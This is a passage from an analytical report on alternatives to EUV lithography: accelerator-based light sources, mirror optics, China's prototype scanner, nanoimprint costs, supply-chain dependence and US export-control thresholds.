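Michizono gives the size of KEK's EUV accelerator as 200 m by 20 m, or 4,000 square metres, and says KEK wants to shrink it. A spare of the same size would double the area needed. xLight plans to put its accelerator in an underground vault beside the factory, which saves cleanroom space and lets soil provide some of the shielding. The vault also makes the machine harder to add to a crowded site.

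An accelerator needs shielding mainly because some electrons leave the beam and produce radiation when they strike the equipment. KEK surrounds its small test accelerator with 1.5 m of concrete at the sides and 1 m overhead, and the radiation outside must stay below 20 microsieverts an hour. Most stray electrons come from a thin halo around the beam. Sakai and colleagues scrape it off with water-cooled copper rods, mostly at low energy, where the electrons do less harm.

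An EUV accelerator would have to lose a far smaller share of its beam. The local shields at KEK's three higher-energy scrapers allow a loss of at most 100 billionths of an ampere at 26 MeV, or 2.6 W. In an 8 MW beam, that is one electron in three million. Thicker walls would allow more loss, but stray electrons also heat the superconducting cavities and damage components. Nakamura and colleagues said in 2023 that even the test accelerator would need better shielding to run at 10 mA.

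Energy recovery makes maintenance easier. At the IR Demo, which ran at less than 50 MeV, staff could enter the vault immediately after the machine had run for hours. Shielding is a familiar problem for accelerator builders and seems unlikely to rule out an EUV source. It is still unproven whether such a source can keep beam losses low for months at full current.

### What the Albany prototype would have to show

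NIST's $150 million award helps pay for the Albany prototype, and Manufacturing Dive reports that partners there can also use EUV lithography tools. Kelez's roadmap lists "first light" and "first wafer out" as separate milestones, but neither would be enough to show that the source can run a factory.

To match ASML's planned source, the prototype would have to deliver at least 1 kW continuously to the scanner, measured after all the mirrors. xLight promises 2 kW. But lighting one scanner takes only a fraction of the output that a shared source must produce, so xLight would also have to run the accelerator at the full current of a production machine while lasing and recovering energy. It could send the surplus light into an absorber, though it would learn more about splitting and steering the light from a test with several beamlines.

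The run also has to be long. If a machine fails at random, a run without a stop shows, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that its average time between failures is at least about a third of the run's length. To show that its machine averages at least a week between stops, xLight would need to run it for about 500 hours, or three weeks, without one. A three-hour run, like KEK's in 2018, would support an average of only one hour. Chipmakers would probably want months of records, including how long each repair took.

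Finally, xLight would have to print wafers and compare them with wafers printed with the same masks and resist on the same type of scanner with a plasma source. Equal or better line widths, roughness, overlay and defect counts would resolve most of the doubts about speckle, resist chemistry and heating. Working circuits would be better evidence. The comparison should last long enough for the scanner's mirrors to reach their normal temperature and for any slow damage to appear.

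xLight's case for reliability depends on a second accelerator taking over from the first, which a single prototype cannot test. If Albany has only one accelerator, that test will have to wait for the first site with two.

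## Whether others can build the mirrors, stages and masks

Even with a perfect accelerator, Chinese chipmakers would still need mirrors, stages, masks and resists good enough for EUV. The nearest alternatives to current suppliers' products range from those of established rivals to laboratory samples.

| Part | Main suppliers for EUV | Nearest alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Illuminator and projection mirrors | Carl Zeiss SMT (Germany) | Changchun Institute of Optics, or CIOMP (China) |
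| Stages and integration | ASML | Nikon and Canon (Japan) and Aishengna (China), all for DUV |
| Mask blanks | Hoya and AGC (Japan) | Research masks (China) |
| Mask inspection with EUV light | Lasertec (Japan) | Esol (South Korea); KLA (US), with other methods |
| Resists | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu (Japan) | Lam Research (US) |

Japanese companies are strong in everything on this list except the mirrors. Yet Nikon and Canon both tried to build EUV scanners and gave up, which Xataka's *ASML advierte* attributes to technical difficulty and cost. China would have to replace nearly every supplier in the table.

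### How much light ten mirrors lose

An EUV mirror has a coating of up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each boundary between layers reflects a little light, and the spacing makes these reflections add up. The best mirrors reflect about 70%, according to ZEISS's *The light behind the digital age*. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, counts four mirrors in a scanner's illuminator and six in its projection optics. If each reflects 70% of the light, the ten together pass 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, so a 500 W source delivers about 14 W. The mask is also a mirror and reduces this to about 10 W before its pattern absorbs any light.

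| Reflectivity of each mirror | Light that passes ten mirrors | Source power needed to match 500 W with 70% mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.8% | 500 W |
| 65% | 1.3% | 1,050 W |
| 60% | 0.6% | 2,300 W |
| 50% | 0.1% | 14,500 W |

A more powerful light source can make up for less reflective mirror coatings. With mirrors that reflect only 60%, the 2 kW that xLight promises each scanner would deliver nearly as much light to the wafer as a 500 W source does with 70% mirrors. However, the first mirror would absorb about 800 W as heat, compared with 150 W.

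Using fewer mirrors would also save light. Shintake has designed a scanner with two projection mirrors and two illuminator mirrors, which would pass 18% of the light even if each mirror reflected only 65%. It would need only a 20 W source to print 100 wafers an hour. But its NA is only 0.2, so it would print lines with a half-pitch of 24 nm, and the finest layers would still need multiple patterning. The design exists only in simulation. Higher resolution takes more mirrors. *High-NA In-Line Projector for EUV Lithography* (2025) describes a version with an NA of 0.7 that needs twelve reflections and passes 1.4% of the light.

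### Why more light does not sharpen the image

*High NA EUV optics* (Wischmeier, Graeupner and colleagues, 2021) links the effect of a mirror's errors to their width. Wide, shallow errors distort the image, which changes line widths and worsens overlay. Narrower ones scatter light into areas that should stay dark, which reduces contrast. The finest roughness scatters light out of the image. A stronger source can replace light lost to fine roughness, but it cannot correct the other errors, because it brightens the misplaced light as much as the image.

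A bump on a mirror shortens the light's path by twice the bump's height. For six projection mirrors with independent errors of typical size σ, the share of light that ends up in the wrong place is roughly:

s = 6 × (4πσ/λ)²

Kaiser (2019), of ZEISS, gives a surface deviation of 50 picometres (0.05 nm) for the mirrors in ASML's NXE:3400 generation. An error of that size misplaces about 1% of the light. An error of 0.2 nm, roughly the width of an atom, would misplace about 20%. With the 193 nm light used in DUV tools, the same 0.2 nm error would misplace only 0.1%, so experience with DUV optics is poor preparation for EUV.

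A mirror maker can correct only the errors it can measure. ZEISS measures its High-NA mirrors several times during production, with a 150-tonne instrument in a vacuum chamber five metres across. A rival would have to develop such an instrument as well as the polishing process. The finished mirrors must also stay in position. *Status and outlook of EUV optics at ZEISS* (Kaumanns, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) reports that ZEISS controls their tilt to less than a tenth of a billionth of a radian. A tilt of that size would move an image one metre away by 0.2 nm.

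ZEISS took 17 years to go from a first EUV workshop in 1995 to series production in 2012. Small systems are much easier to build. In 2004, researchers in Berkeley, California, printed 30 nm lines with two EUV mirrors and light from an accelerator, according to Shintake. They exposed a field of 0.6 by 0.2 mm, whereas a scanner's slit of light is 26 mm wide. Accelerator light has therefore worked with EUV optics, but not over an area large enough for chip production.

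### Keeping the mask and wafer in step

At 220 wafers an hour and about 90 fields per wafer, a scanner has at most 0.18 seconds to sweep each 33 mm field, so the wafer must move at 180 mm a second or faster. At that speed it travels 1 nm, about ASML's entire overlay error, in less than 6 nanoseconds. The mask moves four times as fast, and the two must stay synchronized. In an EUV scanner, both move in a vacuum, where stages cannot easily use air to float or to shed heat.

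China's new DUV scanners are the best evidence of its progress with stages and integration. Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*, identifies their maker as Aishengna, a state-owned Shanghai company that has absorbed teams from two older lithography firms. It reportedly planned about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Potkin's source said the machines needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

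China could also accept low throughput and run its stages slowly, which makes accuracy easier to achieve. A slow scanner needs less light, which weakens the case for an accelerator.

### Masks, inspection and resists

A flaw under a mask's reflective coating can be as harmful as one in its pattern. A bump 3.4 nm high, a quarter of the wavelength, puts the reflected light half a cycle out of step with the light around it and can print as a dark spot. Mask makers can hardly repair a bump under dozens of layers. They can shift the pattern so that an absorbing area covers it, but only if the blank has few flaws and they know where each one is.

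Inspection with longer wavelengths can miss such flaws, so mask makers also use inspection tools with their own EUV sources. These tools need far less power than a scanner, so a weak source like the one from Langdao Silex might be useful for inspection first. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, compared the Chinese company's announcement with the work of Esol, which develops sources for inspection. Ahn told Jo (2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*) that Esol has also printed a pattern with EUV light, but that this meant little for commercial chip production.

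Du, Li and colleagues reported China's first standard-size EUV mask in *32nm节点极紫外光刻掩模的集成研制* (2013). They controlled the width of its features to within 20 nm. A scanner would shrink that error to 5 nm on the wafer, about 40% of the width of a 12 nm line. The result is 13 years old, so Chinese masks are probably better now.

Researchers can develop resists without a scanner by exposing samples at a synchrotron, but they still have to adjust the resist to the mask and the machine that will use it. In The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn says making all these parts work together, including controlling particles and hydrogen inside the scanner, takes decades of experience.

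### The prototype in Shenzhen

The main account of China's prototype EUV scanner is Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the project. Former ASML engineers completed the machine in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's scanners. It fills nearly a whole factory floor because the team couldn't make it as small as ASML's machines and enlarged it to get more power.

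The prototype can produce EUV light, but in December 2025 its optics were still its main weakness and needed considerable refinement. CIOMP had made the prototype operational by feeding the light into its optical system. The team also used parts from old ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, so a scanner built entirely from Chinese parts, which one source called the project's aim, is further away than a prototype that prints chips.

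The official target for working chips is 2028, though insiders consider 2030 more realistic. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, and it took another 18 years for the technology to produce commercial chips. At that pace China would get there in 2043, but it already knows that the technology works and has hired people who helped to build it. Koch, the SemiAnalysis analyst and a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that the project was technically feasible and only the timeline was uncertain. Van Gerven (2025), in *China's EUV "breakthrough"?*, considers even the word "prototype" generous, because hundreds of laboratories could produce EUV light if they tried.

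Public evidence has changed little since then, and in October 2026 the machine still had not made a working chip. Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that month that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date (*Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф*, 2026). ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, called the likelihood of major Chinese competition "still pretty low" (Asianet Newsable, *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’*, 2026). He has an interest in reassuring investors, but Ahn, who does not work for ASML, also thinks China is unlikely to have a high-volume machine within a decade, although it could manage a one-off demonstration.

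None of these accounts gives the prototype's resolution, overlay or throughput. A few working chips by 2030 seem possible, but there is little evidence for volume production by then.

### Whether China needs an accelerator

Reuters does not say what kind of light source the prototype has, but a copy of ASML's machine would probably use tin plasma. 陳 describes Chinese teams working on two plasma sources, one modelled on ASML's and one that heats the material with an electric discharge. Reuters also reports that Lin Nan, once ASML's head of light source technology, leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months.

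Langdao Silex's prototype gives a rough idea of what China could achieve with a plasma source. The Tribune reports that it turns 1,000 W of laser power into more than 15 W of EUV and can run for over 100 hours. Its efficiency is therefore about 1.5%, a quarter of what ASML had reached by 2019. At the same efficiency, a 21.5 kW laser like ASML's would produce about 320 W of EUV, of which roughly 60 W would reach the scanner if losses were similar to ASML's. ASML's scanners printed 125 wafers an hour with 250 W, so 60 W might be enough for about 30 wafers an hour if the mirrors were as good as ZEISS's.

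Plasma looks like the shorter path to China's first EUV chips, because an accelerator would not correct the optics that are now holding the prototype back. An accelerator would be more useful later, once China had a scanner with accurate mirrors and wanted more wafers from it. It could make up for mirrors that reflect poorly, and it produces no tin debris to dirty mirrors that are hard to replace.

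### What shorter wavelengths would require

Moving to a wavelength of about 6.7 nm would make some of ASML's and ZEISS's experience obsolete and let a rival print finer lines without the largest mirrors. At k₁ = 0.3, an NA of 0.33 would give a half-pitch of 6 nm, slightly finer than High-NA EUV at 13.5 nm. ZEISS says High-NA mirrors are about twice as large and ten times as heavy as those for ordinary EUV.

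The mirrors would be smaller but would have to be more accurate. By the formula above, the same surface error misplaces four times as much light at half the wavelength. The coating would also need new materials in thinner layers. Reflections add up when each pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick, so the pairs would shrink from roughly 7 nm to 3.4 nm.

Mirrors for this range reflect only a narrow band of wavelengths. *High-power beyond extreme ultraviolet FEL radiation with flexible polarization at SHINE* says the light must typically stay within a band less than 1% wide, which suits a free-electron laser better than a plasma source. All ten mirrors would have to reflect the same band, so small differences in layer thickness from one mirror to another would waste much of the light.

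Masks would need the new coating too, and a bump of only 1.7 nm would put the reflected light out of phase. The same dose would contain half as many photons as at 13.5 nm, and ordinary resists would absorb a smaller share of them. Even a smaller change in wavelength requires new materials. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (2026) simulates optics for 11.2 nm with ruthenium and beryllium mirrors and a mask with a lanthanum absorber.

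At a new wavelength, ASML would have to replace its coatings, masks and resists like everyone else. But it and ZEISS would keep their lead in polishing, measurement and stages, all of which would have to be better than they are today. Changing the wavelength would therefore do little for a rival still struggling to make EUV mirrors, though it would help one that had almost caught up at 13.5 nm.

### What nanoimprint avoids

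Nanoimprint uses no projection mirrors, so its developers do not need a substitute for ZEISS. Its template is clear quartz, with no reflective coating that could hide flaws. The stage holds the wafer still under the template while the resist hardens, which is easier than keeping it in step with a moving mask, but it must still hold the wafer's position to within nanometres.

But nanoimprint lacks a scanner's fourfold reduction, so the width error on China's 2013 mask would be four times as large on the wafer. A Chinese nanoimprint maker such as Prinano would therefore need electron-beam writers and inspection tools that can handle patterns at their final size, and sensors that align each field to within a few nanometres.

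## What the cost claims amount to

Nearly every claim that an alternative is cheaper comes from the company or laboratory developing it. The claims are also hard to compare, because some concern the price of a machine or light source and others the cost of a process step or a finished wafer.

| Claim | Made by | Date | Compared with | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price "one digit" lower | Canon | 2023 | EUV scanner | No published price |
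| Manufacturing cost up to 40% lower, power use 90% lower | Canon | 2022 | EUV | Company estimate |
| Cost of ownership 43% lower, later 59% | Canon | 2024–25 | DUV immersion | Company estimate for one type of layer |
| Chip cost cut to about a tenth | Prinano | 2026 | DUV, for photonic chips | Company's WeChat post |
| $400 million to build and $40 million a year to run, for 10 kW | KEK | 2023 | Plasma sources | Rough estimate for a design |
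| Cost per wafer about 50% lower | xLight | 2025 | Current EUV | Company claim |
| Tool cost of $50 million | Substrate | 2026 | High-NA EUV | Company claim |

### Where Canon's percentages come from

Canon has not published a price for its nanoimprint machine. Its chief executive, Fujio Mitarai, said at the launch that the price would be "one digit less than ASML's EUVs", according to Data Center Dynamics. This presumably means tens rather than hundreds of millions of dollars. Lim (2024) reports in *Canon, best known for its cameras and printers, wants to undercut ASML* that Canon made the same claim to the Financial Times. Koch and Patel also think a four-station machine most likely costs about a tenth as much as an EUV scanner.

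The savings of 43% and 59% are relative to DUV immersion, though they are sometimes taken as savings over EUV. They come from an IEEE Spectrum article, quoted at length in the forum post *Semi-OT*, in which Canon's Iwamoto compares nanoimprint with DUV immersion for a dense array of contact holes 20 nm wide. Resnick and Iwasa (2018), in *Nanoimprint lithography and a perspective on cost of ownership*, examined the same kind of array, which needs multiple patterning with DUV but would need only one imprint.

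The 43% saving assumes 80 wafers an hour. The 59% saving is a target that assumes 100 wafers an hour and templates that last 340 lots, or 8,500 wafers. The article's wording is that the cost drops "to 59 percent", but that would be a saving of only 41%, so Iwamoto probably meant a reduction of 59%.

Canon's cost comparison with EUV is older and vaguer. EIS's *Canon to build nanoimprint factory to challenge ASML* (2022) cites a Nikkei report that Canon expected manufacturing costs up to 40% lower than with EUV. Canon's Choi also gave SPIE a figure of up to 40%, but for three-dimensional structures made with one imprint instead of several patterning steps. If the two figures have the same origin, the saving Nikkei reported is also over multiple patterning, not over a single EUV exposure.

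### What an EUV scanner costs now

ASML's sales figures are the best guide to current prices. According to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, its EUV system sales reached €11.6 billion in 2025, an average of €242 million for each of the 48 machines. Stock Analysis' *ASML Holding N.V. (ASML)* lists 2024 sales of €7.86 billion for ordinary EUV scanners and €465 million for High-NA ones. ASML's *Financial performance* reports that these sales rose by €2.6 billion and €0.7 billion, respectively, in 2025, so the 44 ordinary scanners sold that year averaged about €238 million each and the four High-NA scanners about €290 million.

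Press estimates vary more. heise online's *Lithography systems* gives €170 million to €200 million for an ordinary scanner, which fits the 2024 average of €187 million better than the 2025 average. Tom's Hardware's *Pat Gelsinger turns to particle accelerators* puts the NXE:3800E at $240 million to $250 million. For High-NA, estimates range from €350 million in heise online to nearly $500 million in an article by 莊. Substrate's claim that its tool costs a tenth as much is based on the top of that range.

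The average price of an ordinary scanner rose 27% in a year, largely because ASML sold more of its faster model. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML tells investors that this model prints 220 wafers an hour instead of 160, with a "commensurate increase in the sales price". Chipmakers' cost per exposure therefore fell much less than the higher speed suggests. If xLight's laser made scanners more productive, ASML could likewise keep part of the gain by raising its prices.

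### When a cheap imprint tool stops being cheap

For one layer, the cost per good wafer is roughly:

C = [(P/T + R)/Q + m/N] / Y

P is the price of the tool, T its life in years, R its running cost per year, and Q the number of wafers it patterns per year. A mask or template costs m and lasts for N wafers. Y is the share of chips that the layer leaves working.

| | EUV scanner | Imprint machine |
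|---|---|---|
| Price | $240 million | $24 million |
| Running cost per year | $15 million | $1.5 million |
| Wafers per hour | 220 | 100 |
| Tool cost per wafer | $25 | $6 |
| Mask or template cost per wafer | $5 | $5 |
| Total per wafer, before yield | $30 | $11 |

The example assumes that both tools last ten years and work 80% of the time. The scanner's running cost is KEK's estimate for a plasma source alone, and the imprint machine's is assumed to be a tenth of that. The EUV mask costs $500,000 and lasts 100,000 wafers, in line with the ranges Koch and Patel give for photomasks. The template lasts 2,000 wafers, as Canon claims, and costs $10,000. That price is a guess, since Resnick says only that copies are cheap compared with a master and that their cost depends on how fast the copying machine works.

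On these assumptions, the imprint machine could slow from 100 wafers an hour to 22 before it lost its cost advantage over EUV. Low throughput alone is therefore unlikely to make nanoimprint more expensive, although a factory would need more machines and floor space.

Template life matters much more. If a $10,000 template lasts only 50 wafers, as Koch and Patel report from customers' trials, it adds $200 to the cost of each wafer, and the total is almost seven times that of EUV. The template has to last about 400 wafers to match EUV's cost. If it lasts only 50, it can match EUV only if it costs no more than about $1,200, including inspection and its share of the master. A $500,000 master that yields 100 copies adds $5,000 to the cost of each copy, though copying the copies would spread the expense further.

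The EUV figure may be too low, because it assumes the scanner runs at its rated speed. At the 43 wafers an hour that Chen estimated for SK hynix, an EUV exposure would cost about $134. Nanoimprint with 50-wafer templates would still be more expensive, at $206.

Yield has the largest effect, and the formula understates it. In the formula, a 99% yield raises the imprint cost only from $10.60 to $10.70. But a chip that fails because of one bad layer also wastes the money spent on its other layers. If a finished wafer costs $10,000, losing 1% of its chips wastes $100, five times the $20 saved by imprinting the layer. That saving covers an additional yield loss of only 0.2%.

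Memory makers can tolerate more flaws, and they would save more than $20 a layer wherever one imprint replaces several DUV exposures and etches.

### Reworking KEK's comparison

KEK's paper has the most detailed public cost comparison between an FEL and plasma sources. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that a 10 kW FEL would cost $400 million to build and $40 million a year to run. They put a 250 W plasma source at $20 million plus $15 million a year, and multiply those figures by four to compare the two at 1 kW.

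Over ten years, the FEL would cost $800 million, or $80 million per kilowatt. Four 250 W plasma sources, which together produce one kilowatt, would cost $680 million. But ASML has since produced 1,000 W from one source, so the comparison should no longer assume four. If a 1 kW source cost as much to build and run as a 250 W one, its ten-year cost would be $170 million.

| Arrangement | Ten-year cost per scanner receiving 1 kW |
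|---|---|
| FEL with ten scanners | $80 million |
| Two FELs with ten scanners, all costs doubled | $160 million |
| FEL with only three scanners connected | $267 million |
| 1 kW of plasma light at four times the cost of 250 W | $680 million |
| 1 kW plasma source at the cost of a 250 W source | $170 million |

The table assumes that all the FEL's light reaches the scanners and that its running cost stays the same however many are connected. It also leaves out interest. Including it would make the FEL look worse, because half the FEL's cost comes before it produces any light, whereas the plasma source's purchase price is only 12% of its ten-year cost.

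A single FEL needs at least five connected scanners to be cheaper than the lower-cost plasma case. A factory that adds scanners gradually might take years to reach five. With a second accelerator as a backup, the FEL would be only slightly cheaper even with all ten scanners connected.

The comparison depends most on the running cost of the plasma source. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this cost to frequent replacement of the collector mirror, so it would fall if collectors lasted longer. If running a 1 kW source cost $7.5 million a year instead of $15 million, its ten-year cost would total $95 million, not far above the best FEL case.

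KEK's estimate for the FEL is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese researchers testing particle accelerator for chipmaking* reports that in 2021 KEK estimated the FEL would cost $260 million to build and about $25.7 million a year to run. Both estimates rose by more than half in two years. The article also says the cost of the mirrors between the laser and the scanners is unclear.

KEK's figures can also be used to check xLight's cost claim. Tom's Hardware reports that Pat Gelsinger, the former Intel chief executive who joined xLight, claims its laser cuts capital and operating costs threefold. KEK's FEL would cost $40 million per kilowatt to build. At that cost, a threefold saving on capital would require a 1 kW plasma source to cost $120 million, which is six times KEK's figure for a 250 W source and about half the average price of a complete scanner.

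### Electricity per kilowatt of light

| Source | Electricity | EUV light | MW of electricity per kW of light |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEK's FEL design | 7 MW | 10 kW | 0.7 |
| xLight's FEL design | 4 MW | 16 kW | 0.25 |
| 250 W plasma source | 1.1 MW | 0.25 kW | 4.4 |
| 500 W plasma source | 1.1 MW | 0.5 kW | 2.2 |

For the same amount of light, KEK's FEL would use about a third of the electricity of a 500 W plasma source, and xLight's about a ninth. xLight's saving per scanner is smaller because it would supply each scanner with 2 kW of light. That would take 0.5 MW, compared with 1.1 MW today. A 1,000 W plasma source would narrow the gap further, unless its stronger laser needs twice the power. The xLight and 500 W plasma figures come from Black and colleagues, and the others from Nakamura and colleagues.

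KEK's figure is almost three times xLight's, partly because KEK made cautious assumptions. It allots 3.2 MW to refrigeration, including a 50% margin, and 1.3 MW to the microwave supply, which it assumes is only 30% efficient. Infrastructure takes another 1.5 MW and other components 1 MW. KEK also divides the total by 10 kW of light, although its simulation gives 17.8 kW.

Dividing by 17.8 kW lowers KEK's figure to 0.39 MW per kilowatt. Removing the refrigeration margin lowers it to 0.33, and doubling the efficiency of the microwave supply lowers it further to about 0.30. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about margins and output, not from a fundamentally better xLight design. Black and colleagues give only a total for xLight, so the remaining gap could come from better equipment or from items missing from that total.

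They also say that cavities coated with a niobium-tin compound could halve xLight's consumption to 2 MW. Slides from xLight (2024) list the same cavities as a future option and give an energy saving of 35%.

Canon's 90% power saving also depends on which scanner the imprint machine is compared with. Koch and Patel calculate that a 90% saving would mean the imprint machine draws about 100 kW, or 1 kilowatt-hour (kWh) per wafer at 100 wafers an hour. An EUV scanner whose source draws 1.1 MW uses about 5 kWh per wafer at 220 wafers an hour, so the saving is 80%. An older scanner with a 250 W source, printing 125 wafers an hour, used almost 9 kWh per wafer, which makes the saving close to 90%. *Semi-OT* confirms that Canon made its comparison with a 250 W source, though Canon refers only to "advanced logic exposure technology".

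None of these differences affects the cost of a chip much. At an assumed 10 cents per kWh, 5 kWh costs 50 cents, compared with about $30 for the whole EUV exposure. A year of electricity for one plasma source costs about $1 million. Lower consumption is more valuable to a factory that cannot get enough power from the grid or has to reduce its emissions.

### How much of a wafer's cost is at stake

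A cheaper lithography tool can save at most what lithography costs, plus the cost of any other steps it makes unnecessary. If lithography accounts for 20% of a wafer's cost, halving the lithography cost reduces the wafer's cost by 10%.

Patel and colleagues write that one EUV scanner can produce more than $650 million of finished wafers a year. In the example above, the scanner costs $39 million a year, or 6% of that value. Writing it off over five years instead of ten raises the share to about 10%. The wafers' value includes the chipmaker's profit, so the scanner's share of manufacturing cost would be higher, roughly 12 to 20% if half the value is profit. These figures leave out masks, resist and inspection.

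A new light source can save even less, because it replaces only part of the scanner. 陳 estimates that the source accounts for about 15% of a scanner's material cost. If xLight's laser were free to buy and run, and raised each scanner's output by 50%, it would save about 4% of the wafers' value, or 8% of their cost if half the value is profit. This calculation takes 15% off the scanner's price, removes the entire $15 million annual running cost, and spreads the remaining cost over more wafers.

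xLight's claim of a "~50% per wafer cost reduction" therefore cannot apply to the whole wafer unless the laser also saves a great deal elsewhere, such as through higher yield or fewer exposures. Another page by xLight describes the 50% as a reduction in EUV cost and gives 20% for a total. If that total is the cost of the wafer, EUV must account for 40% of it, at least twice the estimate above.

xLight also promises billions of dollars in additional annual revenue per scanner. If a scanner now produces $650 million of wafers a year, 50% more output would add $325 million, and only if the rest of the factory could process the additional wafers.

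Substrate could save more because it wants to replace the whole scanner and avoid multiple patterning. Patel and colleagues say $40 million is the right order of magnitude for its tool, close to the company's own figure. Substrate claims its wafers will cost 50% less than today's, but the analysts' model of a 5 nm-class process gives a saving of 25% even under the most favourable assumptions. They still consider that a large competitive advantage.

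Substrate's most ambitious goal is to cut the cost of a leading-edge wafer from an estimated $100,000 to less than $10,000 by the end of the decade, according to Bits&Chips. The $100,000 appears to be a forecast, since 莊 says wafers may pass that level around 2030, so the reduction looks larger than it would against today's cost. A tenfold reduction would also require Substrate to make nearly every step besides lithography much cheaper.

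Prinano's claim for photonic chips has the same problem. According to the South China Morning Post, the company says nanoimprint could cut chip manufacturing costs to about a tenth of what they are with DUV. Cheaper patterning alone could do that only if lithography made up at least 90% of the cost. The claim is more believable if it covers only patterning, since Prinano's machine prints a whole wafer at once.

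## Effects on supply chains and export controls

Some buyers would pay more for an alternative to EUV if it freed them from a supplier they could not rely on. But each alternative also depends on a few suppliers, and governments already restrict exports of some of those suppliers' products.

### Who would depend on whom

Nanoimprint would shift dependence from the Netherlands and Germany to Japan. For the layers it imprinted, a chipmaker would need machines from Canon, templates from a company such as DNP, and a resist that works with both Canon's inkjets and the templates. Japanese companies already lead in EUV resists, so they are well placed to supply imprint resists. The United States would keep some influence because much of Canon's process comes from its subsidiary in Texas.

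Templates could become the tightest chokepoint because they wear out. Suppose a flash maker imprints one layer on 100,000 wafers a month. An EUV mask might last for all of them. If a nanoimprint template lasts 2,000 wafers, as Canon claims, the factory needs 50 templates a month. If it lasts 50 wafers, as in the customer trials Koch and Patel describe, the factory needs 2,000 templates. At Canon's target of four copies an hour, one copying machine could make 50 templates in about 13 hours, but it would need 500 hours, more than two thirds of the month, to make 2,000.

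A template maker that stopped deliveries could halt chip production within weeks. Stockpiles would protect only existing products, since every new chip design needs new master templates. A chipmaker could buy its own machine for copying templates, but it would still need the masters.

The Dutch company ASML already relies to some extent on an American supplier for its machines, its subsidiary Cymer. If a factory switched to a free-electron laser, the main change would be that ASML would not own the American supplier. TRUMPF would also lose its drive-laser business at that factory.

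xLight would in turn depend on makers of accelerator parts. KEK's design uses 64 superconducting cavities in its main accelerator, so a site with two such lasers would need 128. Research laboratories have been the main customers for these cavities, and a few of them hold much of the expertise. xLight works with Los Alamos, Fermilab and Cornell University, according to Converge Digest's *xLight Secures $40M for EUV Free Electron Lasers for Semiconductor Manufacturing*. Cavities last far longer than templates, so a shortage would mostly delay new lasers and leave existing ones running.

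If China had both an accelerator and its own scanner, its chipmakers would no longer depend on ASML. But the accelerator's builders would need domestic suppliers of cavities, undulators and, for steady-state microbunching, very stable lasers. Work on Shanghai's SHINE facility should give Chinese suppliers practice with some of these parts.

Foreign chipmakers could also come to depend on Chinese tools, for example if Prinano sold cheap imprint machines abroad. CNA's *US lawmakers target Chinese chipmaking equipment imports by CHIPS Act grant recipients* reports that American lawmakers introduced a bill in November 2025 to stop companies that receive CHIPS Act grants from buying Chinese chipmaking equipment for ten years. The bill would let the government grant waivers for tools that neither the United States nor its allies make. Such a waiver would be hard to justify for an imprint machine,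 because Japan's Canon also sells them.

### Who is paying

The US Commerce Department's $150 million award to xLight began as a preliminary agreement in December 2025. In return, the department was to receive shares, which Jacobs says would probably make the government xLight's largest shareholder (*Ex-Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger is back in chipmaking with an xLight deal*). NIST announced the final award in June 2026 and said the money was for building and demonstrating a prototype laser at Albany. The announcement doesn't specify the laser's required power, a deadline or the size of the department's shareholding. If the department did receive its shares, it now partly owns a company whose exports it also licenses.

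Reports conflict on how much private money xLight has raised since then. Dina, citing The Information, reported on 24 June 2026 that the company was in talks to raise $350 million, with Boardman Bay Capital Management and Bain Capital expected to lead the round. A day later, DoNews' *xLight获1.5亿美元C轮融资推进EUV自由电子激光器研发* (2026) said xLight had completed a $150 million round.

The $350 million figure is more credible as the amount xLight was seeking. The DoNews item names no investors and carries a notice that an AI model wrote it. Its figure may be the $150 million federal award, reported by mistake as the size of the round. The $350 million figure also fits the total of about $550 million that 陳 expected after the round, since it adds up to $540 million with the federal award and the $40 million xLight raised in 2025. There is no public confirmation that the round has closed.

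xLight needs the private money. The $40 million and the federal award together come to less than half of the $400 million that KEK estimated for building a 10 kW laser, although a first prototype could be smaller.

Public support in Asia is harder to compare. Japan funds KEK's component development, and Shanghai funds design work on the Zhangjiang ring. The lawmakers behind the bill on Chinese tools say in background material that China has invested more than $40 billion in its chip industry, with a focus on manufacturing equipment. That sum is over 250 times the award to xLight, but it covers every kind of chipmaking tool.

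### What American export rules cover

The main American thresholds come from a December 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) amended and clarified parts of it a month later. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* (June 2026), Washington had made no substantive change to its controls on chipmaking equipment since the December rule.

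| Item | Threshold | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners using light or X-rays | Wavelength below 193 nm | 3B001.f.1.a |
| Scanners using light or X-rays | Wavelength of 193 nm or more, resolution of 45 nm or finer, overlay of 1.50 nm or less | 3B001.f.1.b |
| Scanners using light or X-rays | As above, but overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm | 3B993.f.1 |
| Imprint machines | Features of 45 nm or less | 3B001.f.2 |
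| Imprint machines | Overlay better than 1.5 nm | 3B001.f.5 |
| Imprint machines | Overlay above 1.5 nm and up to 4.0 nm | 3B993.f.2 |
| Imprint templates | Designed for chips listed under 3A001 | 3B001.i |
| Add-ons for the scanners above | Raise wafers per hour by more than 1% | 3B993.f.3 |

The rule omits the unit after "1.5" in 3B001.f.5, but the matching entry in 3B993 makes clear that it means nanometres.

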